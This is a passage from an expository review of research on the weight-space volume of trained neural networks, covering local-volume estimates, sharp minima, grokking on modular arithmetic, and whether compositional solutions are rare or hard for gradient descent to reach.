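In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate a different volume, the amount of weight space around one trained network in which networks behave almost identically to it. This "local volume" can be large or small for a network that generalises well, and it doesn't include similar networks elsewhere in weight space.

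Scherlis and Belrose choose a random direction, change the weights along it until the network's output probabilities differ by more than a set amount, and record the distance r. For a network with n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over many directions. The exponent makes this average hard to estimate. In a network with 4,810 weights, one of the sizes they used, a distance that is 10 per cent longer counts about 10¹⁹⁹ times as much. A random sample nearly always misses the longest directions, so the plain method greatly underestimates the volume. They reduce the error by sampling more often in directions where Adam's records of past gradients suggest that changing the weights has little effect.

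For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that a random draw from its initial distribution would land in this region with probability about 1 in 10³⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The negative base-2 logarithm of this probability is a description length, the number of bits needed to specify the network's behaviour to someone who knows the initial distribution. It comes to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight. Morris and colleagues measured a storage capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight in other transformers. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is a reason to treat 39 as an upper limit, especially since the method tends to underestimate the region's volume.

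Comparisons between networks are more useful than the absolute figures. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another with an added term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the second generalised worse and had a smaller local volume. This result agrees with the volume hypothesis, although a network trained to make mistakes is an extreme comparison.

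Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which training draws weights exactly in proportion to their posterior probability. They think it more plausible that the size of each region determines which one training ends up in, while slopes determine where it ends up within that region. They also suggest that Adam may generalise worse than plain SGD because its rescaling partly cancels the advantage that simple functions get from occupying more of weight space. If this is right, Adam could also make compositional solutions less likely wherever they are the simpler ones, but their experiments do not test this.

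### When the larger region contains the worse solution

The results are less favourable when the networks compared were trained on different amounts of correct data. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained some networks on 60 MNIST images and others on all 60,000. The second group also fits the 60 images, so both groups are possible results of training on the small set. The networks trained on 60 images scored 67.5 per cent on the test, and those trained on all 60,000 scored 97.7 per cent. But the volume around each network, measured using only the error on the 60 images, was much larger for the networks that scored worse.

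When data are scarce, a poor solution can therefore occupy more volume than a better one. As Fan and colleagues added images, the regions around the poor solutions shrank quickly and then disappeared, because those networks no longer fitted the data. The regions around the better solutions usually shrank too, but more slowly, so more data helped by eliminating the poor solutions. In the lookup-table experiments, more training items may also have helped by ruling out weights that store answers.

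A type of solution can have a small local volume and still be common, because it may occupy many separate regions. A thousand regions of size 1 together contain more weight settings than one region of size 100. Fan and colleagues use this possibility to explain some of their exceptions, in which training found networks with smaller local volumes than others that also fit the data. To confirm it, they would have to count the regions, which their method cannot do.

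### Modular arithmetic and grokking

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers or matrix factorisation, which do not test composition, so even if it proved one side right, the question of composition would remain open. The closest measurements are of grokking on arithmetic, where a network replaces stored answers with a general rule.

Fan and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on about a third of the possible examples of arithmetic modulo 97, and the networks grokked. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, training error barely changed while test accuracy rose sharply. The local volume fell throughout this period, even before test accuracy began to rise. The general solution therefore had a smaller local volume than the memorising one.

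*How to explain grokking* (2024) proposes the reverse. In its account, training first reaches a narrow ravine of weights that fit the data, then drifts at random into a wide valley where the arithmetic rule lies. The explanation borrows from thermodynamics, in which a system tends towards the state that can occur in the most ways. The proposal is theoretical, whereas Fan and colleagues measured the volume. They also cite earlier evidence that networks progress steadily towards the rule during the delay, which fits poorly with random drift.

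Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, favour the thermodynamic view on different grounds. They treat training error as the energy of a physical system. A liquid that cools too quickly becomes glass because its particles stop moving before they reach a more stable arrangement. In their account, ordinary optimisers reduce training error so fast that the network gets stuck in a memorising solution, and the long delay before it generalises corresponds to the slow relaxation of glass.

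"Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?" reports that generalising solutions have an entropy advantage in grokking, meaning that they fill more of the weight space than memorising ones, and that this advantage is larger than in earlier work. If so, memorisation comes first because training reaches it quickly. The paper also introduces WanD, an optimiser that applies the Wang–Landau idea to weights that move like particles. According to its summary, WanD removes the delay before generalisation without any constraint on the weights.

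WanD's solutions generalise despite their large weights, which shows that a network can reach the general solution without a penalty on large weights. This is a counterexample to explanations of grokking based only on weight size. It does not refute the account of Varma and colleagues, in which weight decay gradually favours the more efficient mechanism, because that account applies to ordinary training with weight decay.

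The results of Fan and colleagues and of Zhang, Shang and colleagues seem to conflict, but both may be right. One team measured the space around individual networks, and the other estimated the total number of weight settings with a given accuracy. General solutions could each occupy a narrow region and still outnumber memorising ones if they occur in many places. The networks and training methods also differ, which may explain the disagreement instead.

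Modular addition is also an imperfect test of composition. It tests whether a network can find a rule for one operation that works on new inputs. A network could succeed without being able to pass the result of one function to another.

### Rare, or hard to reach?

In Liška and colleagues' 2018 search, about 0.75 per cent of trained networks scored above 90 per cent on withheld inputs. Nobody knows the corresponding share among all weights that fit the training data, whether or not training would reach them. Evolutionary search, which the paper also proposed, could show whether another method finds compositional weights more often, but not how common such weights are, because it would select for them.

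Some earlier results suggest that compositional weights may be more common than they appear from training. For the chains of six random tables, composing would have required 14,040 fewer stored entries than memorising. If every entry fixed one two-valued weight and nothing else mattered, 2¹⁴⁰⁴⁰ times as many weight settings would compose as memorise. Yet gradient descent found a solution that scored zero on new chains. The calculation is a reason to measure the volume of each kind of solution, but it can't replace that measurement because it ignores the connections between the tables, which may need many more weights than the tables themselves.

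Ali's experiments with weight decay are stronger evidence that the search itself matters. Moving the decay from the first quarter of training to the second raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 15 to 93 per cent. The data, the architecture, the distribution of initial weights and the set of weights that fit all stayed the same, so a difference in volume cannot explain the improvement.

The missing measurement is the share of compositional solutions among all weight settings that fit the training data, with the settings drawn from the same distribution as the initial weights. For the lookup tables, its meaning would depend on how it compares with the success rate of training:

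| Share of fitting weights that compose | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| about 1 in 100 | Training finds composition about as often as random sampling would. |
| about 1 in 2 | Compositional weights are common, but gradient descent has trouble reaching them. |
| about 1 in 10⁵⁰ | Compositional weights are rare, and gradient descent strongly favours them. |

Guess-and-check could not provide this number. The 384 training answers for pairs have six bits each and the 64 for single tables have three, for a total of 2,496 bits, so a network that answered at random would fit them all once in about 10⁷⁵¹ attempts. The Wang–Landau algorithm might succeed. Pakman and colleagues have already handled a case with 600 MNIST labels in ten classes, which amount to about 1,990 bits, and the lookup task is only about a quarter larger by this measure. The walk would record accuracy on withheld table pairs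 instead of on test images.

The main obstacle is that their method used two-valued weights. Recurrent networks and transformers may not be able to represent the compositional solution with such weights, and even if they can, it may make up a different share of solutions than in ordinary networks. Researchers would therefore also have to train the same two-valued networks by gradient descent and compare how often each method finds the compositional solution.

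Scherlis and Belrose propose a complementary measurement, the volume of initial weights from which training leads to a particular behaviour. This volume corresponds almost exactly to the probability that SGD produces that behaviour. When the probability is near 1 per cent, it is simpler to estimate it by repeated training, as in the 50,000 runs of 2018. Their method would be useful when compositional runs are too rare to count, for example if a direct model composes random tables only once in a billion runs.
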